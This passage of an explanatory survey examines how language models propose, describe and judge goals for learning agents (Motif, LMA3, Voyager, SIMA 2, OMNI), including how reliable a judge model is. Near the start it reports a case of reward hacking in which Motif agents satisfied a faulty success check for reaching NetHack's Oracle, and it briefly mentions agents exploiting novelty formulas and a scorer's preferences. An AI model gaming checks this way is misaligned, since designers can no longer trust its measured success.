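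Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition: two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own produce bad behaviour together. The name is slightly misleading, since the success check was faulty from the start. Agents trained on the task reward alone never got far enough to exploit it. *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such stories by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), retells the case and passes on the researchers' guess that the motivation derived from the language model made the agent's search more powerful, which exposed it to rarer parts of the game. That seems the better explanation. (Dharna and colleagues give the success rate as 40%, higher than the original paper's figure.)

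The prompt mattered here as well. Klissarov and colleagues reworded it without changing its meaning much, mainly by calling the game's texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and by asking the model to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained with the new wording went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on the ordinary score task. A designer could not have told from reading the two prompts which one would lead agents to the mold.

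Under a stricter check that counted success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating, Motif still found the Oracle in some games, though less often. People set the aim of finding the Oracle, and the agent found a way to satisfy their test for it, so this isn't an example of an agent adopting an aim of its own.

### Images in place of captions

ELLM and Motif need text describing what is happening, which most robots don't have. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 which of two images was more interesting, then trained a reward function on its answers, much as Motif does. Their agent also learns to predict what will happen next, and gets an extra reward when several of its predictors disagree. Without this extra reward, an agent in a small NetHack-style puzzle picked up a key, went to a locked chest and hovered there, because standing at the chest with the key already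 counted as interesting and opening it would end the episode. With the extra reward, the agent opened the chest more often. On a simulated desk, a robot arm trained this way handled most objects more than arms driven by uncertainty or novelty alone, although this result comes from three runs.

The reward gets worse when one object hides another in an image, so Sancaktar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a second camera angle on the desk. They also found that the agent partly repeats behavior from the first batch of images, which came from an agent exploring whatever it couldn't predict. People contributed less to the prompt than in ELLM or Motif. In one version, GPT-4 described the desk from a picture, and the robot arm handled the objects about as often as it did with a description written by the researchers.

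## LMA3: a language model names, proposes and scores the goals

An ELLM agent could earn rewards only for behaviour that its captioner could describe. The Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent, or LMA3, has no such limit, because a language model writes the descriptions too. Colas and colleagues presented it in August 2023 at the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents. It works in CookingWorld, the simulated kitchen, and its goals can span a whole episode, such as bringing the onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher.

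### Getting goals from other people

People get most of their goals from one another. Colas and colleagues argue that an agent learning alone can't be expected to arrive at goals such as clapping to encourage a performer, finishing college or learning the piano. People pass on some goals deliberately, through advice, books and online tutorials. Language itself also transmits goals, since a word like "vegetable" can lead a learner to treat carrots and onions as one kind of thing.

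Ideally, people would teach the agent, but it needs thousands of attempts, more than anyone would sit through. Colas and colleagues therefore use a language model, which they call a crude stand-in for human culture.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whom Colas and colleagues had discussed in their 2022 essay. In his account, a child first manages a task with a caretaker's spoken guidance, later talks itself through the task aloud, and finally does so silently. LMA3 skips the first stage because the caretaker's guidance is built into the agent from the start. In the essay, Colas and colleagues also called for agents that test and revise what they learn from their culture. LMA3 can't do that, because the agent's experience in the kitchen affects only what goes into the next prompt and doesn't change the language model.

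### One episode in the kitchen

Every episode starts with the kitchen in the same state, with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. Only about 30 to 50 of the 143 commands are possible at any moment. For example, the agent has to pick up the knife before it can cut anything.

Late in training, an episode begins with ChatGPT reading the record of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. Its instructions are to propose a "new, interesting, or creative goal" and choose two to four items from the list that lead to it. One proposed goal was to serve a meal of fried yellow potato and roasted red apple on a dining chair. Its subgoals were to fry the potato, cook the apple in the oven and put both on the chair.

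The agent runs its stored sequence of commands for each subgoal in turn. One time in five, it breaks off the last sequence at a random point. It fills any remaining steps with random commands, favouring those it has used least, so it sometimes does things the language model did not propose.

ChatGPT then relabels the attempt by reading its record and listing up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not it was aiming for them, along with the step at which it reached each one. In a separate call, ChatGPT judges whether the agent achieved the main goal, each subgoal and each listed goal. For each listed goal that passes, the agent stores the commands from the start of the episode up to the step where it reached the goal. If it already has a sequence for that goal, it keeps the shorter one.

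In the first episode, the agent has no goals and acts at random. During an opening phase of 4,000 episodes, it picks with equal probability from the goals it has already reached, so that it learns simple goals before ChatGPT starts combining them.

LMA3's goal-conditioned policy is therefore a lookup table. It works because the kitchen always resets to the same state. If someone moved the potato from the counter to the fridge, the stored commands for slicing it would probably fail. Colas and colleagues accepted this limitation to save money. Their experiments took 550,000 calls to ChatGPT, which cost about $4,400 at the public price, or about $240 for each full run. They estimated that training a large neural network as the policy would raise the cost of each run to about $22,400. *SAC-GLAM* (Gaven, Romac and colleagues, 2024) later combined relabelling with agents whose language model picks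 the actions and keeps learning from its attempts.

### What the agent learned

Colas and colleagues ran each version of the agent five times, using gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, including "wield the knife", "waste food" and "refrigerate the yellow apple". Descriptions count as distinct if they are worded differently, so putting a potato in the "cupboard" and putting it in the "cabinet" are two goals.

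Colas and colleagues wrote 69 goals of their own to test whether the agent had also learned ordinary skills. They paired each type of command with the objects it applies to, and added the goal of preparing the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook. They used fixed programs rather than ChatGPT to check success. Most versions of LMA3 reached a large share of these goals.

Then Colas and colleagues gave the trained agents an oracle, a program that recognises all 69 goals without error. It searched the agents' stored sequences for any that reached a goal. LMA3's success rate rose to 98% with no further practice in the kitchen.

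The earlier score was lower because the agent had done things that ChatGPT hadn't named. ChatGPT could list at most ten goals per episode, and the prompt asked for the most interesting ones. Suppose the agent opens the fridge, takes out the parsley and slices it, and ChatGPT writes "prepare a green ingredient". The agent now has a sequence of actions that opens the fridge but hasn't stored one under "open the fridge".

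So the 98% measures what the stored sequences contain, which is more than the agent could do on request. The test is also fairly easy. Almost all of the 69 goals need only one key command after the agent has fetched a few things, and a version of LMA3 without the goal generator also scored 98%. Colas and colleagues didn't test an agent that took random commands for 10,000 episodes and then got the oracle's help, so it's hard to tell how much ChatGPT's goals contributed.

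The cookbook recipe is harder. The agent has to take cilantro and parsley from the fridge, find the knife, slice the parsley, prepare the meal and eat it. With the oracle's help, only two of the five LMA3 runs managed this.

### Measuring variety

Nine thousand descriptions could still be mostly about picking things up. To check, Colas and colleagues used Hill numbers, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. According to *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), the ecologist Mark Hill introduced them in 1973. In LMA3's case, the "species" is the stem of the first word in a goal, so "slice the potato" and "slice the apple" both belong to the species "slice". If pₛ is the share of goals with stem s, the Hill number of order q is:

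D^q = (Σ pₛ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q determines how much rare stems count. Suppose an agent has 100 goals, of which 70 start with "slice", 20 with "open" and 10 with "hide". The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At q = 0, every stem counts equally, and the result is simply the number of stems, 3. At q = 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

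D¹ = exp(−Σ pₛ ln pₛ) = exp(0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230) = exp(0.802) ≈ 2.2

This is an effective number, meaning the agent's goals are as varied as if they were spread evenly over about 2.2 stems. If they were split equally among the three stems, the number would be 3. Colas and colleagues report the Hill numbers for q = 0 and q = 1.

Hill numbers treat any two species as completely different, which *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists as one of their shortcomings. This is a problem for verbs because, as Colas and colleagues acknowledge, "grab" and "pick up" have different stems but can mean the same thing. If the three stems in the example were "slice", "grab" and "pick", merging the two synonyms would leave shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and reduce the effective number from 2.2 to about 1.8. An agent's effective number could therefore rise from 1.8 to 2.2 just because ChatGPT used a second word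 for the same action.

### A few examples, thousands of goals

This weakness affects how to interpret LMA3's most striking result. The prompt for describing achievements included two sample records with 11 example descriptions, such as "roast a white onion" and "go to the corridor". Colas and colleagues replaced these descriptions with more abstract ones, such as "slice and cook an orange ingredient", "open three containers" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". They call the new examples human advice.

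The diversity of goals rose and stayed higher for the rest of training. The goal generator added only a little by comparison. The new examples, a few sentences written by people, influenced thousands of goals. More goals combined several actions, and slightly more used a category such as "fruit" instead of a particular object. The agents also discovered more goals that no other agent in the experiments had found.

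Colas and colleagues also rewrote the passage of sample reasoning that came before each set of examples. The new passage recommends mentioning consecutive steps as an interesting way to describe goals, which is practically an instruction. (The printed prompt has ten new examples, although the paper reports 11.) In a separate comparison, removing the sample reasoning from the prompts sharply reduced diversity.

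ChatGPT may also have imitated the style of the examples. To measure abstraction, Colas and colleagues counted goals that included words such as "and", "three", "ingredients" and "container", and the new examples use several of these words. Copying them would raise the score even if the agent did exactly the same things in the kitchen.

The new descriptions could still have changed what the agent did, because it later practises and combines the goals that ChatGPT has named. But the diversity measures all depend on wording, so they can't show whether this happened. On the 69 hand-written goals, after the oracle's search, the agents did about equally well with the abstract examples (98%) and the plain ones (99%). Counting the different final states of the kitchen would have been more informative. Colas and colleagues suggest measuring exploration from behaviour in future work.

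They also write that LMA3 can learn goals relevant to humans "completely autonomously". That is true in the sense that nobody gave it a list of goals like the 192 sentences the partner in IMAGINE provided. But people told ChatGPT what an interesting goal looks like, and its suggestions followed that guidance.

### Why so many recipes?

ChatGPT's proposals for complex goals were much less varied than its descriptions of what the agent had done. Colas and colleagues report that the proposals were all recipes, such as vegetarian or colourful ones, and attribute this to the limited kitchen environment. However, one of their examples, rearranging an apple and a potato in the cupboard, is not a recipe.

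Their explanation is well supported. More than half of the 69 hand-written goals, which cover the kitchen's main commands, are about cutting or cooking something, and combining two to four such actions will usually produce a dish. CookingWorld is also designed for cooking. *TextWorldExpress* (2022) describes it as a game in which the player prepares a meal from a recipe, and *LeDeepChef* (2019) shows a similar game that opens with the message "Check the cookbook in the kitchen for the recipe." The same sentence appears in the longest of the 69 goals. Colas and colleagues don't state whether the records ChatGPT read included this opening message, which would have prompted it to propose recipes.

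But the kitchen also allowed other goals. ChatGPT's descriptions of the agent's behaviour included tidying the knife away in the cutlery drawer and packing potatoes and apples into the dishwasher. It could have proposed more goals like these, and the examples in the goal generator's prompt, which were about doing the dishes and preparing a fire in the chimney, would have encouraged that. So the narrow kitchen probably isn't the whole explanation, and ChatGPT's bias toward what people usually do in kitchens is likely another part.

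A third possible influence is the sample reasoning for describing achievements, which included praise for a player's "time-extended commitment to prepare a recipe". This may have led ChatGPT to describe more of the agent's behaviour as cooking, and those descriptions were then added to the list it used to build its proposals.

One way to separate these explanations would be to keep the kitchen's rules but give every object and command an invented name, so that ChatGPT's knowledge of kitchens would be of little use. If it still proposed mostly the equivalent of recipes, the rules would be responsible. More varied proposals would mean that its expectations about kitchens had narrowed them before. Colas and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

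### How reliable is the judge?

LMA3 uses ChatGPT's judgments to determine what it has learned. To test these judgments, Colas and colleagues had people label 100 records, of which 56 were successes and 44 were failures. ChatGPT missed 9% of the successes and counted 9% of the failures as successes.

How far to trust a judge's verdict of "success" depends on how often the agent succeeds, as well as on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge is right 91% of the time, for successes and failures alike, and the agent succeeds in only 100 of 1,000 attempts at hard goals. The judge accepts 91 of the 100 successes and 81 of the 900 failures, so only 91 of its 172 verdicts of "success", or about 53%, are right.

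*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula. If θ is the true success rate, q₁ the share of successes that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of failures that it rejects, the share of attempts judged successful is:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the correct verdicts of "success" and the second is the false ones. With q₁ and q₀ both at 0.91, the results for different success rates are:

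| Attempts that really succeed | Attempts judged successful | "Success" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 55% | 93% |
| 30% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 17% | 53% |
| 2% | 11% | 17% |

The first row matches the mix of records in the test, where the judge appears to perform well. It probably also does well on achievements ChatGPT has just listed, since most of those should be real. Its verdicts are less trustworthy for ambitious new goals, which the agent may rarely reach, and any verdict of "success" is wrong if the goal is impossible.

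The 9% figures are uncertain because they rest on only about five missed successes and four false ones. With four errors in 44 failures, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate of false successes runs from roughly 4% to 21%. In the example with 100 real successes in 1,000 attempts, between about a third and nearly three quarters of the "success" verdicts could therefore be right. The error rate probably also varies with the goal, since it is easier to tell whether the agent sliced a potato than whether it wasted food.

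LMA3's rule of keeping the shortest sequence makes a false success more harmful. Suppose the agent has a correct sequence of six commands for slicing the potato, and the judge later accepts a sequence of four commands that leaves the potato whole. The agent keeps the wrong sequence because it is shorter, and can recover only by finding a correct sequence of three commands or fewer. More practice also gives the judge more chances to err. If its errors were independent, the probability of at least one false success in ten failed attempts at a goal would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%.

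A correct verdict can also come with the wrong step number. One of the plain examples in the prompt gives step 84 for cutting a yellow potato, but in the sample record the player picks up the potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85. If ChatGPT made the same mistake and the agent stored the commands up to that step, they would leave out the slicing. The error rates cover only whether the agent reached a goal, so they don't show how often the step number was wrong.

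Researchers can correct an overall success rate for the judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the formula above for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the success rate measured by LMA3's judge is 17.2%, the corrected rate is (0.172 − 0.09) / 0.82, or 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. LMA3's denominator of 0.82 is large enough to avoid this problem. But the correction can't identify which verdicts were wrong, so it would make the reported success rate more accurate while leaving the bad sequences in the agent's memory.

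A second check might catch some of the mistakes before the agent stores them. LMA3 checks every description in a separate call, but with the same model that wrote it, so the check may repeat the original error. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels failed attempts with gpt-4o-mini and verifies the results with Qwen2.5-72B, a different company's model. The prompt for Qwen2.5-72B includes an instruction not to defer to the first model.

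Another approach is to have the language model write the test for success in advance. In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, the model generates each goal as code for a reward function, and the agent chooses among these goals based on its learning progress. The code applies the same test to every attempt, and a person can read it. But if the code defines a tidy kitchen incorrectly, for example, that error will apply to every attempt too.

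## Voyager: a Minecraft agent with a self-made curriculum and a library of skills

LMA3 stored each skill as a fixed list of commands, which worked only because its kitchen always reset to the same state. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored skills as short programs that can check the situation before acting, so its agent could reuse them in a new world. The agent, Voyager, plays Minecraft, a game set in a vast, randomly generated landscape of blocks. The game sets no final goal, but it has a technology tree, in which a player makes a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds.

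Voyager sends text to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and doesn't train a neural network. It keeps everything it learns in its stored programs and in two lists, one of completed tasks and one of failed tasks.

### Proposing, coding, storing

Each cycle starts with the curriculum. GPT-4 reads the two lists and a description of the agent's state, which can include its inventory, its health, and the blocks and creatures within 32 blocks. It reasons briefly about the agent's progress and names one task. The program doesn't measure learning progress, so GPT-4 has to guess from the lists what the agent could manage next.

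GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task, using ready-made commands for actions such as mining a block or crafting an item. The program runs the function in the game and collects any error messages. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, compares the task with the agent's new state to decide whether the agent has succeeded. If it hasn't, the critic suggests a fix, and GPT-4 rewrites the function. After four failed rounds, the program adds the task to the list of failures and GPT-4 proposes another, though GPT-4 can return to the failed task later.

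A function that the critic accepts goes into the skill library. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a description of the function, and another model turns the description into a vector. For each new task, GPT-3.5 writes general advice, and the program uses this advice and the latest feedback to find the five stored functions with the closest descriptions. The program gives these five to GPT-4 to use when writing new code. In a test of 309 searches, the right function ranked first 80% of the time and in the top five 96.5%.

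The paper prints the error messages and the repair for one task, crafting a stone shovel. With the other steps filled in from the published algorithm, it goes like this:

1. The agent has cobblestone and a crafting table, and GPT-4 proposes "Craft 1 stone shovel".
2. GPT-4 writes a function that crafts the shovel directly. The game returns two messages: the shovel needs two more sticks, and the sticks need two more planks.
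3. GPT-4 rewrites the function so that it counts the sticks and planks first. If there are too few, the agent chops an acacia tree, makes planks, turns them into sticks and then crafts the shovel.
4. The critic finds a stone shovel in the inventory and accepts the function.
5. GPT-3.5 describes the function, the program stores it, and the task joins the list of completed ones.

Stored functions can call one another, so Voyager can build complicated skills from simple ones. For example, the function for smelting five pieces of raw iron first checks whether the agent has a furnace and, if not, calls an earlier function that makes one. The stored code is less general than it could be, though. GPT-4 was instructed to write reusable functions that check for every item they need, but the smelting function always smelts five pieces and never checks for iron or coal.

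The critic works from text and mostly from the final inventory, so some of its verdicts are doubtful. Its prompt says the agent has eaten if its hunger bar is full, so an agent that was never hungry would pass an eating task without eating. Wang and colleagues report the opposite mistake, where the critic didn't recognize spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider, but they don't give an overall error rate. Still, the agent found 73% fewer kinds of item without the critic.

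### Results from three runs

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, with 160 prompting iterations per run. An iteration is one round of writing code and trying it in the game. The agent collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of 63.

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three other ways of using GPT-4. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. No available language-model agent worked in Minecraft without changes, so they had to adapt these three, which were designed for text tasks. They told all three to explore the world and get as many items as possible. AutoGPT averaged 19 items, Reflexion 5 and ReAct 3, so the widely quoted figure that Voyager got 3.3 times as many items is a comparison with AutoGPT, the best of the three.

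The next table gives the average number of iterations before an agent made its first tool of each kind:

| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in 1 run of 3 |
| Voyager without the library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |

ReAct and Reflexion never made a tool. Voyager made wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, a ratio that comes from dividing 92 by 6, but the 92 is uncertain because AutoGPT's three runs had a standard deviation of 72. The published lists of items also don't match the table. One of AutoGPT's three lists contains no tools, yet the table shows AutoGPT making iron tools in every run. The lists and the table may come from different runs.

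Voyager's own results have held up better. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) reran Voyager with GPT-4 Turbo, and it averaged 8, 10 and 27 iterations for the first three levels. It also found a diamond in two of three runs without being told to look for one.

For the transfer test, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. GPT-4 split each task into steps. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 iterations on average, while the three adapted agents failed every time. The library mainly saved time, since Voyager without it still succeeded in 11 of the 12 attempts but took 26 to 36 iterations. When AutoGPT used Voyager's library, it went from no successes to four out of 12, so the stored programs were also of some use to another agent.

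Later Minecraft agents store other things in memory. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (2024) lists systems that keep successful plans, a graph of knowledge combined with past experiences, or a record of what happened where and when.

### Replacing the curriculum

To find out how much GPT-4's choice of tasks mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced it in two ways.

In the random version, the program picked each task from 101 items that Voyager had obtained in earlier play. The agent discovered 93% fewer items, which would leave about four. But the random curriculum was a weak baseline, because it could call for a diamond sword before the agent had any wood, and an agent gains nothing from failing such a task. So the result shows that order matters in a game where nearly everything depends on something else, but not that GPT-4 chooses well among the tasks an agent could actually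 do. To test that, the program would have to pick at random from the items within reach at each moment, which it could work out from the game's recipes.

The hand-made curriculum was a list of ten tasks, starting with mining three logs and ending with mining a diamond. Wang and colleagues plot its result without giving a number, and report that it fell short of GPT-4's curriculum because the list ignores the agent's situation. A simpler reason is that the list is short and has a different aim. An agent that completes all ten tasks has made or mined about a dozen kinds of item, plus whatever it picked up by chance, so it was unlikely to match GPT-4's curriculum on a count of different items.

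### What the curriculum prompt contains

Wang and colleagues describe Voyager as exploring "without human intervention", which is true once it is running, but people wrote a good deal about goals into the prompt that GPT-4 receives before it proposes a task. The appendix prints this prompt in full.

The standing instruction is to "discover as many diverse things as possible", complete as many diverse tasks as possible, and "become the best Minecraft player in the world". People usually quote only the first part. The last part points GPT-4 towards what people consider good play, which it could have learned from Minecraft guides, rather than towards diversity.

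More specific instructions follow:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Likely effect on the goals |
|---|---|
| Look for rare resources and upgrade tools with better materials | Sends the agent up the technology tree |
| Use short forms such as "Mine", "Craft", "Smelt", "Kill", "Cook" or "Equip", with a quantity | Limits goals to a few kinds of action, several of which match the ready-made commands |
| Don't make the next task too hard | Keeps goals close to what the agent has already done |
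| Repeat a task only if necessary | Moves the agent on to new items |
| Don't suggest building or digging a shelter, even at night | Keeps the agent travelling |
| Avoid all placing, building, planting and trading tasks | Rules out much of what people enjoy in Minecraft |
| If the inventory is empty, chop down a tree (given as a sample answer) | Supplies the first goal |

The instruction about better materials is almost a description of the technology tree, and Wang and colleagues measured how fast the agent advanced through it. The agent also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents, perhaps partly because it was instructed to keep exploring rather than stay in one place.

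Voyager banned building tasks because the available version of GPT-4 couldn't process images, so the critic couldn't see whether a wall was straight. As with the captioner in ELLM, the system's goals were limited to what it could check. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a successor that adds images, also attributes the curriculum's focus on collecting resources "from wooden to diamond" to the lack of vision. Voyager did build a house and a portal in a demonstration, but only with people either judging the structure by eye or breaking the work into steps.

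The prompt also changes over time. Wang and colleagues release information in stages, depending on how many tasks the agent has completed:

- From the start, GPT-4 sees the agent's equipment, position and nearby blocks, and a shortened inventory limited to basics such as logs, planks, sticks, coal, pickaxes and swords.
- After 5 tasks it also sees nearby creatures, and after 7 the full inventory.
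- After 10 tasks it sees the biome, meaning the type of landscape, and blocks the agent passed recently.
- After 15 tasks it sees health, hunger and the time of day, along with a set of questions and answers about the game.

Wang and colleagues shortened the inventory shown to GPT-4 during the first few tasks so that the agent would begin with basic skills. The shortened list includes only basics such as wood, coal and tools, and omits anything else the agent is carrying, such as a flower. This probably nudges GPT-4's first proposals towards those basics, though GPT-4 can also respond to the nearby blocks from the start.

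GPT-3.5 writes five to ten questions about the agent's situation, each tied to a topic, and then answers them. Its prompt includes sample questions written by people, such as how to find diamond ore, why a stone pickaxe is better than a wooden one, and what to do after crafting a wooden pickaxe. Before GPT-3.5 answers, the program can look up each topic in a Minecraft wiki, but Wang and colleagues call this optional because GPT-3.5 already understands the game well.

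The Voyager paper didn't test the agent with any of these prompt lines removed. Its experiments replaced the whole curriculum at once, so they don't show how much the prompt contributed compared with what GPT-4 already knew.

### Choosing goals or remembering them

People have written a great many wikis, guides and forum posts about Minecraft. A model trained on that text can propose "Craft 1 stone pickaxe" after "Craft 1 wooden pickaxe" because thousands of guides list the steps in that order. The proposal is good, but it is weak evidence that the model can work out what is worth trying in a world it doesn't know. The usual measures are based on collecting different items and making better tools. The guides cover both, so these measures can't distinguish that ability from recall.

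GPT-4 did more than recite, however. It proposed tasks that suited the agent's surroundings, and sometimes proposed a copper sword, which wasn't in the game. It seems to have extended the pattern of wooden, stone and iron swords to copper. Such a guess might be useful in a new game, but it relies on a pattern from the old one.

Two groups have tested what happens when the game's rules no longer match the guides. Yu and Lu changed Minecraft's crafting recipes. Their own agent, ADAM, starts without knowing what its actions do. A language model guesses which items an action requires, and ADAM tests each guess by taking one item away and trying again. In the altered game, ADAM still obtained diamonds, while the agents they compared it with, including Voyager, got no further than raw iron. Voyager has no procedure for finding out that a recipe is wrong. ADAM also used GPT-4 Turbo, and with these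 checks the model identified the requirements in all 35 trials in the altered game, the same as in the ordinary one, so the language model was not the obstacle.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, altered Crafter, the small survival game that Du and colleagues used for ELLM. In one of their worlds, mining stone produces diamonds, and a table costs two diamonds. They built a simplified agent with a skill library based on Voyager and a similar system, JARVIS-1, and compared it with ReAct over nine runs. The reward is one point per achievement, with small adjustments for health:

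| World | Agent with skill library | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Changed terrain | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Changed survival rules, such as hostile cows | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| Changed requirements for tasks | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| All three changes | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The library agent coped with odd landscapes and hostile cows, but not with changed requirements. Tang and colleagues suggest that planning several steps ahead made it less adaptable than ReAct, which reconsiders after every step. They also point out that the library keeps only successful sequences, so the agent has no record of what went wrong. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, though. The library agent scored 5.5 in a world where both terrain and requirements had changed, so how the rules change evidently matters as well as how many do.

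They also gave ReAct written rules. In a world with changed survival rules and requirements, its reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9. In ordinary Crafter it rose only from 7.7 to 7.9, which would make sense if GPT-4 already knew those rules or could guess them from common sense.

These experiments make it likely that much of Voyager's success depended on knowledge from outside the game. But the researchers specified what the agents should obtain, so the experiments tested carrying out goals rather than choosing them. They also put the model's knowledge in conflict with the game, which is harder than lacking that knowledge because the agent has to unlearn what it knows.

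### A test in an undocumented world

Testing whether a model can propose good goals without recalling them would require a world whose rules appear nowhere in the model's training text. A new game that works like existing ones wouldn't be enough. The test would also have to remove familiar names, because a model can infer from "iron ore" that it needs a furnace. Yu and Lu replaced the names of ADAM's actions with letters, and a test could do the same for items and creatures.

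Tang and colleagues also used a program to check that their altered worlds were playable. Every item needed at least one way to obtain it, and there had to be enough of each resource to complete all the tasks. No tool could require itself, so an agent couldn't need a wooden pickaxe to get the wood for its first one.

The prompt would have to be rewritten without its lines about better materials and its sample questions about pickaxes, but the request for diverse discoveries could stay because it applies to any world.

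Choosing a measure is the hardest part, because a technology tree would again reward one designer's idea of progress. An experimenter could count how many of the world's rules the agent discovers, or how many different effects it learns to produce on request. The experimenter could also ask people new to the world to play without a guide and choose their own goals, then compare their choices with the model's.

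Finally, the agent would need to be compared with two others. One would choose at random among the tasks possible at that moment, and the other would be the same agent in the same world with the familiar names restored. GPT-4's proposals are mostly recall if they beat random choice only when the names are familiar. If they still beat it when the names are meaningless, the model is learning something from the agent's experience. The comparison would take many more than three runs per version. The agents on an unfamiliar simulated island, described in a later section, come closer to these conditions than any Minecraft agent.

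*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes fully autonomous Minecraft agents as fundamentally limited by the fixed knowledge of their models, and proposes an agent that asks a person for a small amount of help when it meets something unfamiliar. This should make the agent more capable, but it also gives people another way to influence what the agent does.

### Game agents in 2025 and 2026

In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) built an agent that plays three-dimensional games from the screen, with a keyboard and mouse. This is a much harder task than Voyager's, because Voyager got exact block names from the game and used ready-made commands. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model that the team trained further, mostly on recordings of people playing.

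To let the agent improve without more recordings, the team added two other Gemini models. One, the task setter, uses the current situation to propose an instruction that the agent can probably carry out. The other scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of attempts. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, so its skills are stored in the network's weights instead of in a library.

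The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that they had kept out of the agent's training. They chose it partly because it was recent, available only since June 2024. They treated Minecraft, by contrast, as a test of how far the agent could rely on what Gemini already knew. Choosing a recent game was a sensible precaution, but players had still had about 18 months to write about ASKA by the time the paper came out. The team also acknowledges that ASKA involves the same gathering, crafting and building as the games the agent had trained on.

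In the first experiment, people supplied a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. The agent initially succeeded at less than a quarter of them but eventually passed the threshold on all of them. Its average score also overtook that of people with several hours' experience of the game. However, the same Gemini model scored both the training attempts and the results, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning behavior that the model scores highly.

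In the second experiment, the task setter chose the tasks. The team prompted it to concentrate on skills relevant to progress in the game, including gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. They also gave it the agent's scores so it could assign more practice where the agent was weak, for example with ASKA's unusual crafting menu. To test the agent, people then told it what to do at each stage of the technology tree. It got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence of learning than the scores, but both the prompt and the test are based on progress through the game, as they were with Voyager.

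The SIMA Team also trained the agent in photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, generates on request. After practice in city scenes, it improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't trained. These worlds didn't exist before the experiment, so nobody could have written guides to them, which removes one part of the documentation problem. But the tasks were mainly about finding things, such as a lollipop in a candy store, and knowing where to look for them doesn't require a guide.

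In other recent systems, the prompt ties the proposals even more closely to a result the designers want. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has a language model write new training tasks as code for Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter. In one prompt, the model is told to create a "new, creative challenge" that should help the agent solve the original game. The model has a lot of freedom in how it trains the agent, since it can alter the world and the agent's starting inventory, but it has almost no choice about the purpose of the training.

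*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) gives the language model even less freedom to choose tasks. The model is given a video of a team of agents fighting another team, along with the agents' win rate, and picks the next task that it judges "interesting". It has to choose from a fixed list of maps and difficulty levels without repeating a combination. If the agents win more than about 70% of the time, it must raise the difficulty or change the map, and if they win less than about 30%, it must lower the difficulty or change the map. A short program could follow the same rules and choose at random among the options they allow. Comparing it with the language model would show how much the model's judgment of what is interesting adds.

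## OMNI and OMNI-EPIC: a language model judges which tasks are interesting

In Voyager, GPT-4 guessed which tasks the agent was ready for. OMNI, short for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness, instead uses ordinary statistics to track which tasks the agent is getting better at, and a language model to judge which of those are worth practising. Zhang and colleagues published the design in 2023. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had earlier developed novelty search, which rewards a program for doing something new instead of for getting closer to a goal, so their criticism of formulas for novelty applies partly to their own work.

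### The argument

Learning progress can't rule out endless trivial goals, and agents exploit formulas for novelty. People, however, can tell what is interesting without a formula. Zhang and colleagues quote US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, "I know it when I see it", and point to children who pick up skills through play and scientists who explore an area before anyone knows what it is good for. If language models have learned this sense from human writing, a designer can ask a model which tasks are interesting instead of writing a formula.

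The argument depends mostly on the claim that language models have absorbed a sense of what interests people. People rarely write about dull activities, so what they write about may differ from what they would choose to do. And a sense of what interests people helps an agent only if the same things are useful for the agent to learn. The experiments provide evidence on both points, though less directly than the paper suggests.

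### How OMNI picks the next task

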